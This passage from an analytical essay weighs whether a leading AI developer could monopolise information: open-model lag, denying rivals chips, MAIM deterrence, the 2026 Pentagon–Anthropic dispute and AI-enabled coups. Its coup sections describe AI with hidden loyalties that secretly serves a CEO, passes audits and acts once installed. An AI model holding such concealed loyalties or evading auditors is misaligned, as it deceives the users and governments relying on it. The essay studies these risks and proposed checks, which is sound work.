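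These figures cover only past progress. On December 3, Kimi had a score of 337 and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Raschka's method shows how long ago a closed model first reached 337, but it can't show how long an open model will take to reach 368.

Open-weight models trail closed ones by more in cybersecurity, which matters to anyone who wants to steal a model or protect one. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, compared models' scores on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. The top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as high as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights had not yet been released. On Epoch AI's general index, open models had trailed by an average of four months between January and May.

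Based on its own tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Moonshot's model matched an Anthropic model from June on three new sets of simulated attacks, and AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held.

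Estimates of how far open models lag can vary greatly with the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. One possible reason is that developers of open models, deliberately or not, train on material that resembles the public tests. Estimates for an older model differ even more. By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. By SemiAnalysis's average of four benchmarks, the same model finally closed the gap to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had launched 16 months earlier.

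The three-month gap is therefore only a rough estimate. For some purposes, it also covers the wrong rivals, because a first developer's closest competitors would probably be other closed developers. Those developers were nearly level in October 2026, when Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's general index and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

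All these comparisons leave out models that nobody outside the company can use. Raschka notes that the closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The real gap is the public gap, plus the time the leader waited before releasing its model, minus the time the follower waited. If the public gap is three months, and the leader waited five months while the follower waited one, the follower is seven months behind. A leader that stopped releasing its best models could get much further ahead while the public gap stayed the same or shrank.

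### When catching up stops

Withholding the best model prevents distillation, since rivals can't train on answers they never see. But it also costs the developer money and makes public information harder to control, because people can't rely on an AI they aren't allowed to use. The developer could get around both problems by keeping the stronger model for research and selling a weaker one, which could still bring in revenue and answer the public's questions. If the public model were a year behind the private one, anyone who distilled it would be copying abilities the leader had a year ago.

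Secrecy fails if somebody steals the model's weights. The leader would have to protect them from foreign intelligence services and from its own employees, some of whom need access to do their jobs. A superintelligent AI might be very good at finding holes in the leader's security, and it could replace some of the people who need access. One theft would undo most of the benefit of having kept the model private until then. But the leader would go on improving its copy, and a thief with fewer chips might fall behind again.

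The leader also has to improve faster than others can copy. Suppose a rival needs three months to build a model comparable to the leader's newest one. If the leader releases a much better model every six months, the rival is level half of the time. If the leader releases one every month, the rival's copy is three models out of date by the time it is ready. Rivals can also use AI to speed up copying, but they still have to wait for training runs to finish and chips to arrive.

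Even if a leader kept its work perfectly secret, rivals could make the same discoveries themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all do their own research, so if all copying stopped tomorrow, they might well stay within a few months of each other. But a developer that did fall behind would have no easy way to catch up, which could be decisive in a fast takeoff. As remedies, Korinek and Vipra suggest laws that require leading companies to share research results, and quick access for outsiders to those companies' most capable tools. Both would preserve ways of catching up that a leader would want to block, though sharing could also spread dangerous abilities.

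Followers would keep the models they already had. As AISI points out, nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. People with copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro and enough hardware can keep running it without permission from Moonshot or any later leader. Such models would remain independent sources of answers, but they would fall further behind the leader's unless their owners improved them.

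## Whether the leader could stop rivals from building their own AI

The leader can keep a monopoly on information only if nobody else can run an AI good enough to check its answers. Even if it left today's open-weight models alone because its own AI was far more capable, it would have to stop every company and government that could build a comparable AI, and keep stopping them as building one got cheaper.

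In the dominance doctrine that Amadori and colleagues describe, the first actor with superintelligence could use threats or attacks to shut down all other AI programmes and make its position permanent. A leader could also use less violent means, such as embargoes or buying its rivals. A company would have fewer options than a state because it can't embargo or bomb other developers.

### Ways to stop a rival

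Chips are the easiest thing to withhold. Miles Brundage, in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), notes that American companies such as Nvidia produce most advanced AI chips in partnership with TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands. A leader would need the governments of most of these places to cooperate. Rivals would notice the embargo when their orders stopped arriving. Checking compliance is harder. Large data centres are easy to find, but a company can use chips in another country, and outsiders can't easily tell what a chip is computing. Brundage mentions a remote off-switch for chips whose owners break the rules as one remedy.

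A rival without foreign chips would try to make its own. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that Chinese AI chips gave between a third and half as much performance per dollar as equivalent Nvidia chips. China could make up the difference by spending more. Denying China energy would be even harder than denying it chips, since it had built roughly as much new generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

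*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes treating AI chips like enriched uranium, because the compute used to train a model predicts its benchmark scores very well. But a bomb always needs some minimum amount of nuclear material, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given level of ability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect that developers will eventually be able to build models more capable than today's best without big data centres. If the number of chips needed halved every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 100 in ten years. Inspectors would then have to watch every small server room instead of a few giant sites.

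Real export controls fall far short of an embargo. The United States has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. In October 2026 China proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft rules cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, and they exempt technology that is already public. Such rules might slow a company that depends on Chinese technology, but they can't stop one that develops its own.

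The leader would not need force if rivals willingly signed a treaty, but they would presumably want its limits to apply to the leader too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when two competing states would both choose to pause work on superintelligence, assuming that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If losing control of AI would be bad enough compared with the value of winning, both states do best by pausing. If it would be less bad and the states are nearly level, both race. The smaller the winner's advantage over the loser, the less harmful a loss of control has to be for a pause to be worthwhile.

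This makes it harder for a leader to get its monopoly by treaty. Rivals who expect the leader to dominate them have the most reason to keep racing, because the winner's advantage is as large as it can be. Solving alignment would also remove the main reason to pause, which is the fear of losing control of the AI.

Aschenbrenner, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, proposed a different bargain. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for limits on who could build it. China would have to trust that promise after losing any means of enforcing it. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, finds it hard to imagine a commitment that would still bind the United States at that point. One possibility is to build AI that refuses to help overthrow foreign governments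 and blocks the creation of any AI without the same safeguard, but a leader might not want to restrict itself in this way.

AI companies are discussing a more modest agreement. In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Developers could pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Followers could catch up while the leader waited at a limit, so the scheme would probably shrink a lead, unless the leader decided whose safeguards were adequate. Developers would also have to agree on how to measure ability. OpenAI's leaders suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected that perplexity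 misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

Buying a rival gives the leader its staff, chips and models without conflict. The leader needs money, a willing seller and regulators who don't object, and it would find it hard to keep a large merger secret. Buying rivals works best within one country, since China is unlikely to let an American leader buy its main AI companies. Founders who sell one company can also start another.

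Sabotage doesn't need the rival's consent, but the leader has to know where the important work is happening and get access to it through hackers or insiders. The leader may be able to stay hidden for a while. Once the rival discovered the sabotage, it would repair the damage, tighten its security, spread its work over more sites and perhaps retaliate. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's uranium enrichment machines, but Iran replaced them and carried on. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that few cyberattacks have had a large effect, even in wars involving countries with strong cyber forces. A superintelligence might be much better at sabotage, but it would have to repeat it each time its rivals rebuilt.

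That leaves military threats, which only work if rivals know about them. The leader needs forces that can reach a rival's data centres, and it has to be willing to accept retaliation. A rival with nuclear weapons could destroy the leader's cities.

### Could a lead of months be decisive?

Aschenbrenner made the best-known case that the leader could stop rivals from building their own AI. He wrote it when the best models were far weaker than today's. *The Free World Must Prevail* uses the example of the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, and 292 of its people died, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to produce a century's worth of military progress in less than a decade, so a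 lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's. If the intelligence explosion was rapid, he thought a lead of "mere months" might be enough.

The arithmetic supports the claim about years better than the claim about months. If military technology advanced by a century in a decade, a three-year lead would equal 30 years of normal progress, but a three-month lead would equal only two and a half. For three months to equal 25 years, progress would have to be 100 times as fast as normal, and the leader would still need time to build the weapons. Aschenbrenner's answer was that software might be enough, because the first superintelligences might be able to hack into a rival's armed forces and shut them down before anyone had built anything new.

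Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being slightly ahead is enough. People who expect a decisive advantage seem to think that if AI capability is divided into numbered levels, an AI at some level N can defeat everyone who has a weaker one, including a rival at level N−1. But there may be no such level, and the leader may need to be at level 30 while its rival is still at level 15. Until then, the rival can try to steal the leader's model or sabotage its work. The paper cites a scale of five security levels, on which AI companies are at level 2 or 3 and only the highest level means protection against top-priority operations by well-resourced states.

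More steps fit into three months when takeoff is faster, so the objection is persuasive at today's pace but much weaker in a fast takeoff, unless rivals can still steal the leader's latest model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that an intelligence explosion would make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, but this can't help its rivals if alignment is solved.

### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect a rival

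Even a huge lead in AI might not be enough to force a nuclear-armed state to stop building its own. In another chapter of the Perry World House volume, the political scientist James Fearon notes that nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. To remove that threat, a leader would need either a first strike that destroyed all of the rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence, and Fearon thinks neither is likely. In a first strike, thousands of things would have to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse, so even a very intelligent AI couldn't reliably estimate its chance of success. The rival can also respond to every improvement the leader makes by disconnecting its launch systems from outside networks, hiding and moving its weapons, adding decoys, choosing its plans at random, and finding ways of delivering a bomb that missile defences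 don't cover.

North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but hasn't been able to stop North Korea from developing its own. Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which depend on size, strength and skill. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win such an auction if it cares more about the outcome. A government that expects the leader to control it forever would care a great deal.

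But this mainly shows that the leader couldn't safely invade. To keep a rival from running advanced AI, the leader might only have to keep disabling the rival's data centres, perhaps without killing anyone. The rival's threat to answer each computer failure with a nuclear strike might not be believable. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses the term "subnuclear dominance" for the ability to subdue rivals while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. Its examples include a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure.

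Fearon accepts that an AI able to find every enemy intrusion while disabling the enemy's communications could greatly strengthen conventional forces, at least in the short run. He also makes an exception for effective mind control, since it would work on the people who decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Only nine countries have these weapons, so most of the world couldn't rely on them for protection.

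Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define something so far beyond human ability as a superintelligence, and prefers to ask what it couldn't do. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. People speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a good reason to be less confident in Fearon's conclusion, but it gives no positive evidence that a disarming strike would work. A leader that attempted one would risk retaliation against its own cities, without having been able to test its plan.

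### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Rivals might sabotage the leader's project before it is finished. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the major powers are already in a situation it calls "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to get superintelligence alone, the others expect that it will either dominate them or lose control of the AI. Both outcomes threaten their survival, so they sabotage the project. Since every state can foresee this, none makes the attempt.

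The attacks would escalate from spying to hidden sabotage, then to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. According to the paper, protecting a project against all of these is impractical. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one, total costs could reach several hundred billion dollars, and insiders or hackers could still compromise it.

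For the threat to work, a rival has to find out in time that a project is close to fully automating AI research. It also has to know which data centres matter, because attacking one that only runs a consumer chatbot would risk a war without slowing that research. The leader has to know that the rival can do serious damage and believe that it would. The paper recommends reducing the risk of mistakes by building data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them. AI inspectors could report whether a site was following the rules without revealing anything else.

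A rival could find it difficult to detect the project in time. The leader may not have released its best models, so the rival would probably need spies inside the company. There may also be no obvious moment to attack. Delaney points out that a leader can gradually add chips and enlarge its training runs without taking a step dramatic enough to provoke a response. But a vague threat can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make NATO countries shoot down one of its aircraft, yet it would probably be bolder if it knew they never would.

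Delaney splits the MAIM argument into three claims, using the United States as the leader and China as the rival:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence (70% likely).
- If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months (60%).
- If both are true, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60%).

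Multiplying these percentages gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as described. The percentages are one researcher's judgement, but they show where people disagree. China might decide not to attack because it feared retaliation or expected to catch up by stealing the leader's model. The United States might think China was bluffing, or move its AI development to protected sites and carry on.

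Governments may hold back from open attacks. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless, and they think many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have seen it. But the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might take a similar risk if it could see that its rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion. An AI race could also make war over Taiwan more likely, because so many of the world's advanced chips come from there.

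Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the threat could also become more dangerous if AI companies learn to keep out spies and hackers, because a rival may then have only missile strikes left to threaten. They expect deterrence to slow AI development for a while but not to stop it permanently, because algorithms and chips would keep improving.

Even six months could be enough for a follower to catch up. But a leader that finished its superintelligence unnoticed could use it to defend itself and sabotage everyone else, so rivals would have to act before they were sure they needed to.

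### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was once in a somewhat similar position. From 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

During the Second World War, American and British officials began buying up the world's known high-grade uranium ore to control the key material for atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, believed a shortage of good ore would help hold the Soviet Union back for many years. But the Soviet Union found enough uranium in Central Asia, East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

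The United States also proposed a treaty. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented a plan for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy work, beginning with the mines. No country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on nuclear weapons and the destruction of existing ones first, and it refused to give up its veto. Soviet leaders thought the plan, which never took effect, would have halted their work while the Americans still had bombs and knew how to make more.

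A few people proposed using force. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, better known for his pacifism, suggested preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. American leaders had practical reasons not to attack. In 1947 they had a few dozen bombs at most, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. In May 1949 an American military committee concluded that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Many Americans also found the idea of starting such a war repugnant, especially against a recent ally.

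American intelligence considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, about four years later than the actual test. Soviet spies had obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it.

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb is evidence that a state can have a decisive weapon to itself, want to keep it that way, and still let the monopoly end. But the comparison is unreliable, partly because American bombs couldn't locate Soviet laboratories or quietly break their equipment. Using them to stop the Soviet programme would have meant killing enormous numbers of people. A superintelligence might be able to find a rival's project and disable it without hurting anyone, which leaders would find much easier to order. Having a bomb also didn't help much with designing the next one, whereas an AI lead can grow by itself.

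Other differences favour the rivals. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack while it was developing its first bomb, but China and Russia already have them. Stolen information would also help an AI developer more quickly. Soviet scientists who had the American design still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, while a thief with enough chips could run a stolen model almost immediately.

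The American government also owned its bombs. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the reactors that made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb, but it never had a bomb of its own. A company that built superintelligence would own it from the start, but it would still need a government to impose export controls, sign treaties or threaten rivals with military force.

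## Whether a company could escape its own government

The first company to build superintelligence will do it inside some country. That country's government can tax the company, regulate it, prosecute its executives, cut off its electricity or send police into its data centres. A company that wanted a lasting monopoly on information would have to make its own government unable or unwilling to use these powers.

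### What the Pentagon did to Anthropic

In 2026 the US government used some of its powers against Anthropic, a leading AI developer. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but refused to allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

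The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next. On February 24 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors. Or Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

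Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the broader ban. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other label, although it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" in the meantime (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic therefore lost its Pentagon work but could keep working with other agencies.

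Lin's final ruling, in August, was almost entirely in Anthropic's favour. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic straight after calling it a threat. A week after the ruling, a Pentagon official said that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The label under the other law was still in force.

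In September the D.C. Circuit upheld that label by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority reasoned that the Pentagon couldn't be sure Claude would work when needed. Anthropic's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed the Pentagon to use it in a military operation overseas. Lin had given such refusals less weight. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic promptly helped to fix the problem.

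The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin thought the government wanted to make an example of a critic. The appeals judges thought it had excluded a supplier for refusing an essential contract term, which doesn't violate freedom of speech. Because the cases concern different laws, one ruling doesn't cancel the other. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

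A government can cut a leading developer off from public contracts within days, while the courts take months to decide whether that was legal. But the Pentagon's measures didn't stop Anthropic from building better models, and by December it had the leading public model. The Pentagon could also do without Claude. Hegseth told Anthropic that there were many other vendors and that none had raised the same concerns. If Anthropic had been the only company with an AI good enough to defend the country, the government could not have credibly threatened to stop buying from it. It would have had to force the company to cooperate, as Hegseth also threatened to do.

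### When there is no other supplier

Cotra argues that a fast takeoff could leave a government unable to protect itself from an AI company. People will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Software developers already use it to find and repair security holes before attackers exploit them. Auditors may need it to catch AI-assisted fraud, and armies will need it to defend against other armies' AI. People can manage this dependence while several companies sell AI of similar quality. If one company gets far enough ahead, neither human institutions nor its competitors' AI may be able to protect anyone against its AI. Cotra writes that we might then have to rely entirely on the leading company's AI, such as Claude, for protection against that same AI.

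The company could exploit this dependence by selling the government an AI that secretly serves the company, which would spread disloyal systems throughout the police and the army. It could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the American military, but the government could send in the police while the weapons were being built. Selling a disloyal AI requires no factories, but the plan works only if the government installs the AI in important roles. Both plans would be much harder in a slow takeoff, because the government would have other suppliers and more time to notice.

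A reader called Linch commented on Cotra's essay that the government is much more likely to partly or fully nationalise AI companies. The president and executive agencies could then decide what the most advanced AIs are trained to do and when companies may release them. Hegseth's ultimatum makes this believable, because if the Pentagon was ready to consider compelling a company over two contract terms, it would probably consider compelling one that threatened the state.

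But the government has to act while it still can, and the warning signs may be visible only inside the company, since it doesn't have to release its best model. Seizing the company's buildings and computers might not be enough either, because the AI could be loyal to the chief executive. Officials would then have to retrain it or go back to an older version, perhaps without help from the people who built it.

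Successful nationalisation would end the company's chance of a monopoly, but it would make the state the first developer. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of presidential power and that AI removes those constraints. A president who controlled a superintelligence might be harder to stop than a company, because the president already commands the army.

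### Replacing people who could refuse

As Ball argues, rulers have always depended on people who could refuse to help. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways advanced AI could remove this check, so that a small group or even one person could seize power in an established democracy.

One way to seize power is for the leaders of an institution to replace its staff with AI loyal only to them. Today, a general who wants to overthrow a government needs enough soldiers willing to take part. Robots or drones that obeyed only the general would remove that need. In government offices, loyal AI could take over surveillance, censorship and propaganda. After a coup, strikes would be much less effective because AI could do the strikers' jobs. Even the people who helped the new ruler into power could lose their positions to AI.

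This danger is greatest with heads of state and military commanders, who already control armed forces. A company has no army to automate, but its chief executive could replace with AI the engineers and security staff who might otherwise report a plot or refuse to join it.

A company could infiltrate other institutions through AI with hidden loyalties. Such an AI would appear to serve its users and obey the law while secretly working for somebody else. Human conspirators have to recruit people one at a time, and each person they approach might give them away. Suppose a plot needs 20 officials and each has a 10% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, there is a 12% chance that nobody reports it. With AI, the plotters could corrupt one model and let the government install thousands of copies, without persuading any officials to join.

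Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of AI projects are the most likely people to build hidden loyalties into AI models, although government officials or foreign spies could too. If AI did most of the company's research, a chief executive could order it to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which could then pass it on to later ones. No other human would need to know. Solving alignment would make this easier, because the models would reliably do what the chief executive intended.

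The last way is exclusive access to the strongest AI. Today, someone who plans to seize power needs help from strategists, lawyers, weapons engineers and hackers. These experts can refuse, and the other side can hire people who are just as good. If only a few people can use an AI that is better than all these experts, those people don't need anyone's agreement, and their opponents can't find equally good help. They could use this advantage to gain power until they could carry out a coup.

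A company might need all three. Exclusive access would give it a product that the government couldn't get elsewhere, hidden loyalties would give it influence inside the government, and an obedient AI workforce would keep its own staff from exposing the plan. Taking over its government would also give the company a state's power to impose embargoes and threaten force, which it badly needs against foreign rivals. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar, 2025), a summary of the same researchers' work, suggests that the best strategy for taking over the world might be to seize the United States first, or whichever country leads in AI.

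Much of this depends on governments making the mistake of putting AI into their armies and offices without keeping enough people who could refuse orders or switch it off. Davidson and colleagues expect armies to be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but they worry that competition with other countries will rush them. People would also have less reason to be cautious if they believed researchers had solved alignment.

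A government could also lose control without any plot. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions have served people mainly because they needed people to take part. As AI takes over the work, that need disappears. AI companies would grow richer and could use the money to influence policy and public opinion, which could make them richer still. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI profits would depend less on its citizens. It might also hesitate to shut down a company that earned most of those profits, even if it had the legal power to do so.

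### How likely is it?

The most specific estimates come from a Forethought newsletter, *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, November 26, 2026). It gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved.

Routes that involve a company leader but no head of government account for about 8 of the 23 percentage points of risk, or roughly a third. nonplus puts the figure this low mostly because the company's own government could notice that the company was gaining power and step in. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, and that the elected leader of a democracy teams up with a leading AI company.

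These numbers are rough. nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates. A model like this can keep someone's guesses consistent, but it can't make them more accurate. Small changes to the inputs can also change the result a lot. As a made-up example, suppose a company has to succeed at three steps, with chances of 50%, 40% and 40%. Its overall chance is 8%. Raising the chance of each step by ten percentage points nearly doubles the overall chance, to 15%.

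Someone who sees a 50% chance that both assumptions will come true should cut the 8% to 4%, unless they think a company could also take over some other way. Controlling the future is also not quite the same as controlling public information. A group of 200 executives and officials could monopolize information without counting towards the 23%. A group of 20 could also control the future and leave the press alone.

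Still, the reasoning behind the low figure for companies seems sound. A company acting alone has to beat its government, while one that works with the president can use the government's powers and may not have to escape anyone. The Pentagon dispute shows that companies don't always cooperate, since Anthropic gave up government business to keep two restrictions. It also shows how a government can punish a company for refusing and look for a more willing one.

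### Would the proposed checks work?

Keeping several companies at the same level would be the simplest way to stop one of them from dominating a government. Cotra doubts that anyone could arrange this precisely, and points out that a closer race leaves companies less time to make their AI safe. The lack of time would matter less if alignment were already solved.

Cotra is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. The leading company could then no longer reserve its strongest model for its own research. The government could defend itself with the same AI the company had, and competitors could use it to catch up.

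The rule would need to cover how much access the company sells and how soon. Otherwise, a company could run a model on a million chips of its own and offer outsiders a few thousand at a very high price. Delays could also give the company a large lead in a fast takeoff. If ability doubled every 11 days, as in the earlier example of research at ten times the present speed, a month of safety tests before each sale would leave the company with AI more than six times as capable as its customers'. Selling to anyone also means selling to criminals and hostile states. Davidson and colleagues make a narrower proposal to share the most advanced systems with several stakeholders. Neither kind of sharing protects anyone from a hidden loyalty, and if the model had one, every sale would spread it further.

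Cotra also proposes requiring companies to train their AI to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls that stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly changing this. Such an AI could refuse illegal orders, as soldiers and officials do now, but without the fear of losing a job that can deter them.

The Pentagon dispute suggests how hard it would be to decide what such an AI should do. Federal judges took months to decide whether the government had acted legally, and still disagreed, while an AI may have to decide in seconds. The law may also allow too much. Anthropic argued that existing law wasn't written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon was asking for something very close to an AI that would do anything legal. Such an AI might refuse to help with a coup, but it could help a company lobby against new rules or give the public answers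 that favour the company, since both can be legal. A government with enough control over the legislature could also change the law that the AI obeys.

Both of Cotra's proposals need an outsider to check that companies comply. Davidson and colleagues also want auditors to look for hidden loyalties. These are harder to detect than dangerous answers, because a disloyal AI could pass every test and act only after someone has installed it somewhere important. At the appeals court's hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic had been open about its restrictions, and a company with something to hide would be much harder to investigate.

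Auditors would therefore have to examine how the company trained the model, including its data, its code and who gave which instructions. They would also have to start early, because once AI designs its own successors, a clean record for the latest model is weak evidence of its loyalty if a disloyal earlier model produced it. The auditors would probably need AI to get through all this material, and that AI shouldn't come from the company they are auditing.

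Current arrangements are much weaker. On September 29, 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives the reports or can punish anyone. A board might stop a chief executive who acted alone, but it would be little help if its members supported the plan.

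Hadshar, in the interview with Qureshi, favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI. A legislature could then examine what the president's AI was doing, and courts could handle cases faster. This would help most against a president who wanted to use AI to take over, the source of most of the risk in nonplus's estimate. A partial precedent is Anthropic's August 2025 agreement to supply Claude to all three branches through the General Services Administration, an executive agency that buys for the rest of the government. Six months later the president ordered every federal agency to stop using it. A legislature that wants to check the president would need its own contract and computers.

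Several branches of government could still depend on the same company. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers, so that one provider's AI can check another's. The American government can do this today because several companies have models of similar quality. After a fast takeoff, the other companies' models might be too far behind to detect what the leader's AI was doing.

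## Controlling what people can find and read

A developer that had outpaced its rivals and escaped its own government's control would still have to control how people reach their sources of information. Chatbots are already a common way to look things up. In Pew Research Center's February survey of 5,119 American adults, *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 49% used chatbots, 42% used them to search for information, and 13% used them to get news. Even more, 60%, read the AI summaries at the top of search results.

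Chatbots are still a minor source of news. Worldwide, 10% of people use them for news each week, up from 7% in 2025, but only 1% call them their main source, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). In the same year's survey, 54% got news from social media and video networks and 52% from television, as The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) reports. Press Gazette reports that chatbot use for news isn't rising in the UK or the US. When a big story breaks, 36% of Americans turn first to a news organisation they prefer and 1% to a chatbot, according to a Pew poll in Mediaite's *Overhyped?*.

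No developer is close to dominating the news through its chatbot, but chatbots can affect how people use other sources. In 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked about this, 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% of people said they always or often clicked through to the original articles, so more than half of the users don't regularly check the originals. About a third of chatbot news users ask the chatbot whether a news source is reliable. A developer that biased those answers could damage a newspaper's reputation even if it had no power to close the newspaper.

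### Training data

The first developer can influence its chatbot's answers by choosing the text the model learns from. If a user asks why workers at one of the developer's data centres walked out last week, the answer depends partly on text the developer chose long before the walkout. It could have left out articles critical of its treatment of workers, or included many favourable ones.

Slanted text can affect a model even if its developer doesn't intend it to. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched 189 million Chinese-language documents in an open training dataset for long passages that matched news scripted or curated by the Chinese government. They found 3.1 million matching documents, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Matches made up 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, but their share ranged from 3%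 to 24% among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites would leave most of the copied text in the dataset.

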